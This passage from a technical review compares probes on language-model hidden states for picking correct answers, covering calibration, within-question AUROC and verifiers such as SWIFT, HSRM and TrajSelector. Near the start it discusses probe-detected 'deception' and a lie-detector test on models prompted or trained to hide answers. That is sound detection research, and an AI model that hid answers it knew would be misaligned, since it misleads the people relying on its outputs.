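
- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. The probe may do better mainly because its confidence is better calibrated.
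- In heterogeneity, the probe and the output are each better on different questions.
- In what earlier papers had called deception, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues keep the word in quotation marks because it implies an intention that their data can't show.

They tested two old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers. The third case was common on only one of three datasets, CREAK, which consists of true and false statements. GPT-J's output was right on 50.4% of them, about the same as guessing, while the probe was right on 71.0%. They thought a better prompt might change that result. On science questions, the output scored 84.1% and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two scored 90.5%, so the output contained information that the probe missed.

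Training on labelled examples gives a probe an advantage over the model's own output, so Liu and colleagues also finetuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs. The finetuned model's output beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on the third dataset. A similar control for *Inside-Out* would be to finetune each model on the probe's 2,000 questions and measure how much of the gap in $K$ remained.

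Ranking the right answer above every wrong candidate is stronger evidence of knowledge than classifying separate statements. As Gekhman and colleagues note, recognising that one answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. But the right answer can rank first by elimination, if the probe gives low scores to all the wrong candidates and a middling score to the right one, which is an unfamiliar name.

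A name might also score well whatever the question is. Villuri and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested probes on logical conclusions. A probe had an AUROC of 0.962 when the model was given the premises and 0.817 when it was not, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion was by itself. The premises mattered most for false conclusions made by swapping two roles in a true one, such as who did what to whom. On these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. For the factual questions, the equivalent test would score each name after a different question of the same type. If "Volvo Buses" also came first for a car made by another company, its high score would be little evidence that it is the right answer for the B58.

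Another way to test whether a high score depends on a stored fact is to remove that fact from the model. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses its internal states to identify which one it recognises as correct. Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 when the model had been prompted or trained to hide answers. After unlearning (training meant to remove a fact), recognition fell to the level found for questions whose answers the model had never learned. This suggests that such scores can depend on stored facts. However, a model that hides an answer it could give may differ from one that tries to give the answer and fails.

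Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a different prompt may draw out facts that seem available only inside a model, an explanation that needs no probe. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave models the original passage up to the answer and tested whether the models could supply the rest. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually could. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

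Without a reasoning step, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. The recall test was demanding, because a model passed only if most of its replies were correct on each of four questions, two asking for each half of the fact. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

The passage itself could help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Still, their results suggest that an answer that never appeared in the 1,000-sample experiment might have appeared with another prompt. In that experiment, Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording and told the models to reply with only a name.

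### Getting the right answer into the sample

Reasoning before answering is the best-tested way to raise coverage on factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. They used 1,000 EntityQuestions items of the same four types and SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions. With up to 100 samples per question, reasoning raised coverage for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some sample sizes.

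Most of these questions need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning helps. Part of the effect comes from the extra computation. With Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning replaced by "Let me think." repeated to the same length, single-answer accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. Longer filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified.

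The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. With reasoning off, giving the model a short list of facts taken from the reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed, restored most of the gain in coverage. But the model may make up some of these facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, reasoning that contained false facts led to wrong answers more often. Preferring candidates whose stated facts had passed a check by web search raised accuracy, which suggests that a selector could use the reasoning as well as the answer.

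Another approach is to supply the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers at least two tokens long. Nobody can use this method on a new question, because it requires the right answer. The first token also gives away information, but the result suggests that many models fail at the first token of an answer they could otherwise complete.

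A usable version completes every likely first token greedily. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sok and colleagues tried the most probable first tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. Based on their figures for two groups of questions, at least one completion was right on about 41% of the questions the model had originally got wrong. Sampling 16 answers with step-by-step reasoning gave at least one right answer on 59%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were about 37% and 47%.

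Those are gains in coverage, and some method still has to choose the answer. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 different first characters, at least one candidate was right for two-thirds of the questions. But choosing by the model's own score gained only about as much as beam search, a standard method that keeps several of the most probable partial answers. The model usually continued its original wrong start with more confidence than it continued the right start. A probe might choose better because it doesn't have to follow the model's token probabilities, but Sok and colleagues didn't try one.

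Raising the temperature is simpler. If the right first token has a probability of 0.1% and a single wrong token has the other 99.9%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the right token's probability to about 3%. In a real vocabulary, thousands of unlikely wrong tokens also become more probable, so the gain can be much smaller.

Candidates can also come from a search engine or another language model, because the probe can score answers that the original model didn't produce. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer, they were in effect simulating a source that always supplies the right answer and nothing else. A real source would add some wrong answers, and any of them could get the highest score.

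## Why can an accurate probe be a poor selector?

Sampling more answers helps only if the probe can pick out a correct one. A high AUROC pooled across questions is weak evidence that it can, because a probe can get a high score just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

### Twenty scores for two questions

Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two questions, and a probe assigns these made-up scores:

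| | Correct candidates | Incorrect candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | four scored 0.9, four scored 0.7 | two scored 0.8 |
| Hard question | two scored 0.2 | four scored 0.3, four scored 0.1 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.80. Of the 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, 64 pair a correct answer to the easy question with an incorrect answer to the hard one, and the probe orders all of these correctly. It orders half of the 32 same-question pairs correctly, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. Best-of-*n* gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong. Random choice would also get one of the two right on average.

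If all ten answers to the easy question instead score 0.8 and all ten answers to the hard one score 0.2, the pooled AUROC stays at 0.80, because ties count as half. Calibration becomes perfect, since 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct and so are 20% of those scored 0.2. But all the answers to the same question are now tied, as they always are with a probe that reads only the question.

A probe that can't choose among answers to the same question could in principle still have a very high AUROC on real data. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Qwen3-14B answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. It got 73% of the answers right, and only 266 questions had both right and wrong answers. If half of the answers to these mixed questions were right, a scorer that knew only whether a question's answers were all right, all wrong or mixed would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.96.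 (The result is almost the same with 40% or 60% instead of half.) The paper's probe, which reads a hidden state from each response, had an AUROC of 0.948. No real probe would know the three groups perfectly, but an AUROC of 0.948 alone is not evidence that a probe can choose among answers to the same question.

Question-only probes are useful for other decisions. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one to decide which of four sizes of Qwen 3.5 should answer a question, skipping the sizes that the probe predicted would fail. A second probe then checked the finished answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, this system got 81.8% right in 11.6 seconds per question. Two older methods, which check a smaller model's answer before moving on to a larger model, got about 69.5% right in 11.4 seconds. On another medical dataset, the system was faster but only half a point more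 accurate. Alkiek and colleagues finetuned the language model to make its hidden states predict correctness, so an ordinary probe on a frozen model might do less well.

### Good calibration, weak selection

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* has the most detailed test of whether a calibrated probe can select answers. The researchers used two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They sampled ten responses at temperature 0.6 to each of 1,000 questions from four factual datasets: TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified. Their linear probe read the last token before the answer. They trained it on about 10,000 responses to TriviaQA questions, roughly one per question.

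The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. To measure calibration, they sorted responses into ten bins by score and averaged the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct responses, giving larger bins more weight. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the average gap was 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for the stated confidence. For Ministral, it was 0.023 and 0.247. The probe was also better calibrated than the stated confidence on the other three datasets, although it wasn't trained on them.

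But the probe was much worse at comparing answers to the same question. The table compares it with the frequency of each answer among the ten responses, a simple score that doesn't use hidden states.

| Model | Dataset | Probe's overall AUROC | Probe's within-question AUROC | Answer frequency's within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| | EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
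| | NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| | All mixed questions | – | 0.650 | 0.637 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| | EntityQuestions | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| | NQ-open | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |
| | All mixed questions | – | 0.637 | 0.669 |

The probe contains some information about which answer is right, since its within-question AUROC is above 0.5 on every dataset, but counting answers works about as well. The averages of 0.650 and 0.637 slightly understate the probe's performance, because three of the four datasets differ from the one it was trained on. On TriviaQA it reaches 0.743 and 0.723.

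The researchers then sampled 32 responses to each question and compared three ways of scoring it: whether the response with the highest probe score was right, whether the majority answer was right, and whether any response was right (coverage). The accuracy of a single response, taken from the earlier run with ten responses, is roughly what random choice would achieve.

| Model | Dataset | Single response | Majority vote | Probe | Coverage |
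|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 72.9% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| | EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
| | NQ-open | 44.0% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 24.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.4% | 72.8% | 71.7% | 84.4% |
| | EntityQuestions | 20.7% | 23.7% | 23.1% | 36.3% |
| | NQ-open | 37.0% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 63.1% |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 6.1% | 7.8% | 7.2% | 26.2% |

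The probe beats the vote three times, each by less than a point, and loses five times. Its largest loss is 3.4 points, for Qwen on NQ-open. With 1,000 questions per dataset, most of the other differences could be noise. The probe closes about 30% of the gap between a single response and perfect selection on TriviaQA, but only about 5% on SimpleQA-Verified.

Increasing the number of responses from 16 to 32 didn't improve the probe's accuracy for Qwen on TriviaQA, which stayed at 77.8% even though coverage rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. The choice of layer also mattered little, with accuracy between 74.8% and 77.8% for probes on all 40 of Qwen's layers.

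The paper's main purpose is to train models to state better-calibrated confidence, using the probe's scores as targets. One version uses each response's own score, and another uses the average score of all 20 training responses to the same question. On the three datasets not used in training, averaging reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral. Averaging removes the noise in each score along with any information about which response is right, and for this purpose at least, removing the noise mattered more than losing that information.

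The probe also gave high scores to wrong answers that the model chose consistently. The researchers retrained it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and asked Qwen each test question with the options in four different orders. On questions where Qwen usually chose the same wrong answer in every order, only about 4% of its responses were right, but the probe's average score was 0.67. A probe with good overall calibration can therefore be badly overconfident about a particular group of questions. This isn't a direct test of selection, because a rare right answer could still have scored higher than the wrong ones.

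### When every question is half right

Testing a probe on questions of equal difficulty is another way to find out how much it depends on difficulty. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* comes close to this. The researchers asked two older models, Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, each TriviaQA question ten times and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers. They kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time, so recognising the question does not help a probe predict whether an answer is right.

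In one study, researchers trained Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network on the last token's hidden state. They used questions from all but one of the trivia websites in the dataset, then tested the network on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 56% to 59% for Llama, depending on the layer, and 56% to 58% for OPT, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adjusting the threshold for calling an answer right made no significant difference, and results on two other question sets were similar.

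The same kind of probe did much better on prepared statements. On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, many of which were obviously false, the probe on Llama's best layer was 83% accurate. Accuracy fell to 77% when the researchers chose false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, and to 59% on the model's own answers. So probes that can reject obviously false statements may be far less useful for catching a model's own mistakes.

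This experiment didn't select answers, although *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites it as evidence that hidden states are only weakly useful for selecting them. It compared each answer's score with a single threshold, which is a harder test than comparing two answers to the same question. If right and wrong answers had normally distributed scores with equal spread, an accuracy of 59% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63. That is close to the within-question figures for the reasoning models, but the within-question AUROC in this experiment could be higher if the probe scored all the answers to some questions too high or too low.

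### Length and format can do the same job

Even a high within-question score doesn't prove that a probe detects correctness. It could be detecting answers that are too long or unfinished, which is visible in the text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs every token through the same 48 layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given some facts and logical rules.

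Kirin sampled four complete answers per question and had a linear probe choose one. On 39 mixed questions that weren't used for training, the probe chose correctly 34 times. Random choice would be right 23 times on average, but a selector that used only length and format was right 35 times. Its features included whether the answer had a final-answer line and whether it had hit the length limit.

The reason was that 34 of the 39 questions had at least one candidate with no readable answer. On 26 of them, all the readable answers were right, so avoiding the unreadable ones was enough. Kirin therefore ran a second test in which all four candidates had readable answers:

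| Candidates | Mixed questions | Random choice (expected) | Length and format | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some unreadable | 39 | 23.0 | 35 | 34 |
| All readable | 32 | 20.7 | 24 | 27 |

In the second test, the probe led by three questions, or about 9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −6 to +25, so the probe might be clearly better or slightly worse. The result shows how misleading a comparison with random choice alone can be. It doesn't show that hidden states add nothing, because this is a small study by one researcher.

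Kirin also tried to predict success from the first 48 tokens of an answer, before the model had stated a conclusion. At first, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the model's token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added facts about each question to the baseline, such as the length of the proof and the correct option. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the improvement over the baseline wasn't statistically significant.

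The probe still had some signal when Kirin compared only answers to the same question. In 73 test pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. However, a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. In the larger set of 237 pairs, it ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and 52% of the rest. The probe may therefore be detecting that the model is about to reach a conclusion quickly, which the wording shows just as well.

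On the same test, the probe was right on 57% of pairs for a related model and 53% of pairs on GSM8K. Given the uncertainty, both results are consistent with guessing.

### How much do the results really conflict?

For trivia, these findings agree with the positive ones more closely than the headline results suggest. Across all TriviaQA questions, Orgad and colleagues' probes scored from 3 points below majority vote to 4 points above it, depending on the model. The results for Qwen, 0.7 points above, and Ministral, 1.1 points below, fall within that range. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the average gain over the vote was 1.7 points. The large gains on trivia were measured separately on questions where the vote usually fails.

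Orgad and colleagues' gains of up to 13 points on mathematics and 21 on Winobias are harder to reconcile with the tests of Qwen and Ministral. Those tests included no comparable tasks, so the type of question could account for much of the difference, though there are several other possible explanations.

One possible reason is the probe's position. Orgad and colleagues got better results at the last token of the answer than just before the answer. But in tests on Qwen and Ministral, the position before the answer was always close to the best of the seven compared, which included the last token of the answer. Overall measures could hide a difference between positions, because information about the question's difficulty is available at all of them. Comparing the within-question AUROC at each position would be a better test.

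Training may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. Training a probe on one response per question strongly favors learning how difficult each question is. For Qwen on TriviaQA, differences between questions account for at least two-thirds of the variation in whether a response is right. But Orgad and colleagues also trained on one answer per question, and their probes did well on two of the three tasks. Pairwise training, which compares answers to the same question, would not favor learning difficulty.

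A third difference is that Orgad and colleagues' models had no separate reasoning stage, whereas Qwen and Ministral could reconsider an answer before giving it. Reasoning may remove the mistakes that are easiest for a probe to detect, but this is speculation. Testing it would require running the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The lower sampling temperature, 0.6 instead of 1, could also contribute by making the candidates more alike.

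The choice of baseline also affects how good a result looks. Kirin's first result is a large improvement over choosing answers at random, but no improvement over choosing them by length and format.

Some explanations for why Qwen's and Ministral's probes select answers poorly already look unlikely. Changing the layer, the number of samples or the vector within a layer made little difference to the accuracy of the selected answers. A small neural network was not consistently more accurate than the linear probe, although the published comparison covers calibration and overall AUROC, not selection. The effects of position, reasoning and pairwise training remain untested on the same model and questions.

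### Controls for a selection experiment

A convincing claim that a probe can select answers needs more than its AUROC. The most useful checks are these:

- Report accuracy on all questions, and also on the mixed questions alone, with the number of mixed questions.
- Give the within-question AUROC, and calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Ten answers to one question aren't ten independent tests.
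- Compare the probe with random choice, majority vote and the model's own probabilities on exactly the same candidates.
- Train a selector on length and format, and a stronger one on the full text, using the same labelled answers as the probe. If either does as well, the hidden states may not be adding anything.
- Repeat the test without unreadable or unfinished answers. If the gain disappears, a simple format check would have been enough.
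- Fit the probe again with the labels shuffled. In another of Kirin's experiments, probes with shuffled labels picked a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%, and Kirin couldn't find out why. A real probe should be compared with this result as well as with chance.
- Choose the layer and token by how well the probe selects on validation questions, not by pooled AUROC.

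## Does it work for long reasoning, and how does it compare with larger verifiers?

Small scorers that read hidden states can choose among long solutions about as well as text verifiers with thousands of times as many parameters, except on the hardest mathematics. It is less clear how often they beat a majority vote, because several experiments didn't compare them with one.

### From many hidden states to one score

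A probe has one obvious token to read in a short answer such as "Blaenavon", but a worked solution may have a thousand tokens, and the decisive mistake could be at any of them. A linear probe on the last token can use only the information the model has carried forward to that token, so newer scorers combine many hidden states.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SWIFT. For each token $t$, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. One linear formula turns this vector into a reward $r_t$, and another, followed by $\sigma$, turns it into a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The candidate's score is the weighted average

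$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 2.5, while their plain average is 1.33. With equal weights, SWIFT would be an ordinary linear probe on the average hidden state.

In the examples Guo and colleagues print, the tokens that affected the score most were numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends a response. SWIFT seems to find something like the exact answer token without being given its position. But a solution cut off at the length limit has no end marker, so part of the score may reflect whether the solution is finished.

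Li and Zhu's scorer, HSRM, reads only the final layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, which it detects from line breaks and punctuation. A small transformer, the type of network that language models are built from, then processes these vectors together, so its output for each step can reflect the others. HSRM averages the outputs and computes one score.

Other scorers judge each step separately. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trains a small transformer on every token's internal states and averages its output over the tokens in a step to estimate the probability that the step is correct. A language model given the reference answer labels every step for training. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a whole language model with 0.6 billion parameters as the scorer. It takes the generator's hidden states at the end of each step as input instead of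 words.

The selector still has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and another has four scores of 0.7. The first has the higher mean, 0.725 to 0.70, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.7 to 0.2. Using the minimum makes sense for a proof, where one false step invalidates the whole argument. But it penalises solutions in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, as well as longer solutions, because more steps mean more chances of a low score. TrajSelector uses the mean.

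TrajSelector's training labels are cruder than ReProbe's. Every step in a solution gets the mark of the final answer, although a right solution can contain bad steps. To absorb these errors, the scorer divides its probability among three classes: right, wrong and a "buffer". The loss for one step is

$$-\log(p_{\text{right}}+p_{\text{buffer}}) \quad\text{or}\quad -\log(p_{\text{wrong}}+p_{\text{buffer}})$$

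depending on whether the final answer was right or wrong. Yu, Wang and colleagues report that this works better than using two classes. However, the loss would be zero for a scorer that put every step entirely in the buffer, so the formula alone doesn't explain why training produces useful scores.

| Method | Hidden states it reads | Trained parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One layer, one token | About 4,000 | Linear probe |
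| SWIFT | All layers, every token | 180,000–300,000 | Nearly linear probe |
| HSRM | Final layer, end of each step | 2.1–3.4 million | Small neural network |
| ReProbe | All layers, every token | Under 10 million | Small neural network |
| TrajSelector | Final layer, end of each step | About 600 million | Small reward model |

Of the four newer methods, only SWIFT is close to a probe in the strict sense. The others can do substantial computation themselves, so their success is weaker evidence that the generator had already computed which answer was right. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best answer.

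### Do they match larger text verifiers?

Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT on three generators: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. For each dataset, they trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions with eight solutions each and tested it on 500 questions. They compared it with six published reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also finetuned one of them, EurusRM-7B, on the generators' solutions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three generators and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

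| Dataset | Best published reward model | Finetuned 7B reward model | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 85.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 62.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 72.0% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

The finetuned model is the fairer comparison, because the published ones were never trained on these generators' answers. SWIFT scores 3 to 8 points higher than the finetuned model on four datasets and about the same on GSM8K and CoinFlip. That is impressive for a scorer with fewer than 300,000 weights, though more thorough finetuning might have narrowed the gap.

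A few of the published reward models got worse as the number of candidates grew. On AQuA-RAT, a single answer from Ministral-8B was right 56.6% of the time. Selecting with the original EurusRM-7B gave 48.4% with 4 candidates, 34.6% with 16 and 27.2% with 64. This pattern is expected when wrong answers get the highest scores. With SWIFT, accuracy on the same generator and dataset rose from 75.2% to 78.0%. Combining SWIFT with a text reward model improved accuracy further on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but did little on MATH. The improvements suggest that the two make different mistakes.

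Li and Zhu compared HSRM with a text verifier of about 55 million parameters, trained on candidates from the same generator. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems, with eight candidates per problem. HSRM matched or beat the text verifier in 15 of these 16 settings. It also won all six comparisons on Llama models:

| Generator | Dataset | Text verifier | HSRM | Coverage |
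|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 40.3% | 48.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 75.1% | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 85.2% | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 26.5% | 30.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 43.4% | 47.9% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 52.3% | 56.8% | 87.1% |

On MATH-500, the two scorers are about 4 points apart, but HSRM is still about 30 points below coverage, so most of the possible improvement would come from better scoring of any kind.

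The largest verifier in these experiments was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which is a text verifier that scores each reasoning step. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K, but the reward model did better on the harder sets, especially AIME, a demanding competition for school students. A small scorer is therefore least adequate on the hardest problems. The reward model's lead isn't surprising, since it has about 3,500 times as many parameters as HSRM and was trained extensively on mathematics.

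On GSM8K, HSRM selected the right answer 86.1% of the time using only the last hidden state, compared with 82.2% for the text-only network mentioned earlier. Adding the text to the hidden states didn't help. The gap between the two may come from pretraining, because the text network started untrained and had to learn to process mathematics from the solutions to a few hundred problems, while the hidden states already contain the results of the generator's training. A fairer test would give a pretrained text model the same labelled solutions, as Guo and colleagues did with EurusRM-7B.

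Ni and colleagues also tested how well step scores from ReProbe and from reward models identified incorrect steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This measure is high when a method flags most of the incorrect steps with few false alarms, and random scoring gets roughly the share of steps that are incorrect. On mathematics, random scoring got 0.129, the better hidden-state version of ReProbe got 0.498, and the best 7B reward model got 0.514. The ReProbe version trained on Qwen3-8B's own judgements did slightly better than the one trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

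A model can recover from a bad step, so a scorer that finds bad steps may not choose the right solution. But step scores can be used before a solution is finished, unlike scores that require the final answer. In beam search, for example, Ni and colleagues keep five partial solutions, sample five continuations of each and keep the five highest-scoring of the resulting 25.

### Do they beat simpler rules?

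Li and Zhu also compared HSRM with rules that need no training, such as choosing the shortest solution, the one with the fewest steps, or the one to which the generator assigned the highest probability. The table gives HSRM's accuracy with eight candidates, with the accuracy of the best of these rules in brackets.

| Problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.6% (83.2%) | 92.6% (92.2%) | 95.0% (94.3%) | 95.8% (95.4%) |
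| MATH-500 | 77.3% (76.4%) | 85.8% (86.2%) | 87.0% (86.8%) | 87.8% (87.6%) |
| AIME | 9.1% (7.4%) | 18.6% (18.6%) | 17.7% (19.3%) | 21.7% (21.7%) |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6% (40.0%) | 50.1% (49.2%) | 53.0% (51.4%) | 53.1% (52.5%) |

HSRM wins 12 times, ties twice and loses twice, but its average lead is only 0.6 points. It leads by 1.7 points on average for the smallest generator and by about a quarter of a point for the other three. The comparison is generous to the simple rules, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each setting after seeing the results, and no single rule was best throughout. Still, the lead is small for a method that needs thousands of labelled solutions. (The MATH-500 figures also aren't consistent across the paper: with the smallest generator, HSRM gets 77.3% here but 66.9% in the comparison of training losses. At least one of the paper's tables uses an earlier split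 of the dataset.)

Neither this comparison nor SWIFT's main tables include majority voting. This matters because voting usually does well on mathematics problems, where it beat choosing a random candidate by 4 to 15 points in Orgad and colleagues' experiments.

TrajSelector is the exception. Yu, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, to sample solutions to 260 problems from six recent competitions. The table shows the total number of problems each method got right.

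| Candidates | Random | Majority vote | Best of seven reward models | TrajSelector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 111 | 113 | 121 | 131 |
| 10 | 107 | 108 | 113 | 124 | 148 |
| 16 | 104 | 122 | 122 | 130 | 161 |
| 32 | 104 | 124 | 127 | 137 | 168 |
| 48 | 102 | 130 | 130 | 143 | 171 |
| 64 | 107 | 144 | 136 | 150 | 183 |

The paper's main result is that TrajSelector beats the vote by 4.61 percentage points with 32 candidates, averaged over the six competitions. In the table, this lead is 13 problems, and with 64 candidates it is six. Whether the 13-problem lead is more than luck depends on how often exactly one of the two methods was right. The lead would be convincing if this happened on about 20 problems, but borderline if it happened on about 40. TrajSelector leads at every sample size, though always on the same 260 problems.

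With 32 candidates, TrajSelector solved seven more problems than the vote when Qwen3-4B was the generator, and three more when Qwen3-14B was. The paper reports an average of 67.86% for TrajSelector with the 14B model, which would be 7.6 points above the vote, but the six competition scores it lists average 62.3%, which is 2.1 points above.

These results are the best evidence here that a scorer of hidden states can beat the vote on long reasoning, but they don't show that using hidden states caused the improvement. TrajSelector was trained on about 134,000 of Qwen3-8B's own solutions, whereas other teams had trained the seven reward models on other data. A natural control would be a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the text of the same solutions. Yu, Wang and colleagues also limited every solution to 10,000 tokens. Some of TrajSelector's gain over random choice could come from recognising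 unfinished solutions, although this would explain less of its lead over the vote if the vote ignored solutions with no answer.

### How much of the reasoning does the scorer need?

On GSM8K, HSRM gained surprisingly little from reading the hidden state at the end of every step instead of only the last one. Accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.3%, and within-question AUROC rose a bit more, from 0.691 to 0.714. Li and Zhu also tried a simpler network that processes each step separately and averages the results, so it can't compare one step with another. It did about as well as the transformer. The last hidden state seems to hold most of the information these scorers can use, at least for short problems.

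The result was clearer for models that reason at length before answering. Li and Zhu turned on the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models and applied HSRM to either the whole response or only the part after the reasoning.

| Generator | What HSRM reads | MATH-500 accuracy | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reasoning and answer | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| | Answer only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
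| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning and answer | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| | Answer only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

Ignoring the reasoning improved the ranking for both models. Li and Zhu attribute this to the fact that a model may pursue a wrong idea and then drop it, so a hidden state from the middle of the reasoning can reflect an error that no longer matters. The result also suggests that TrajSelector, which scores only the reasoning, might improve if it scored the written answer that follows.

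The large rise in AUROC for the 4B model added less than a point of accuracy. AUROC counts only questions with both correct and incorrect sampled answers, and there may have been few of them. The accuracy figures look like averages of three runs on 100 problems, so a single problem could make that much difference.

### Can a score taken before the answer separate candidates?

Language models often act by calling software, and each call needs the right values. For example, a request for a database's performance between 3 and 9 a.m. Beijing time needs the database's ID, the names of the measurements, and start and end times converted to UTC. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe to predict whether each value will be correct. The probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes the value, and a candidate call's score is the average of the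 probe's predictions for all its values.

This may work because, once a candidate has written a wrong start time, the hidden state before the end time reflects the error and lowers the next score. Candidates with the same text so far still get the same score for the next value, even if one then writes the right time and the other a wrong one.

The paper doesn't discuss this point, but its prompts suggest part of the answer. On ParamBench, the benchmark that Yu, Sun and colleagues built, the model writes out some reasoning before the values, so candidates can differ from the first value on. On the other benchmarks, the prompt asks for the values alone. The gains from reranking were much larger on ParamBench. Here is the share of calls with every value correct, for models that Yu, Sun and colleagues hadn't finetuned, with one greedy candidate and eight sampled ones:

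| Generator | ParamBench: greedy | ParamBench: reranked | ComplexFuncBench: greedy | ComplexFuncBench: reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 37.7% | 36.1% | 37.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 16.7% | 26.6% | – | – |
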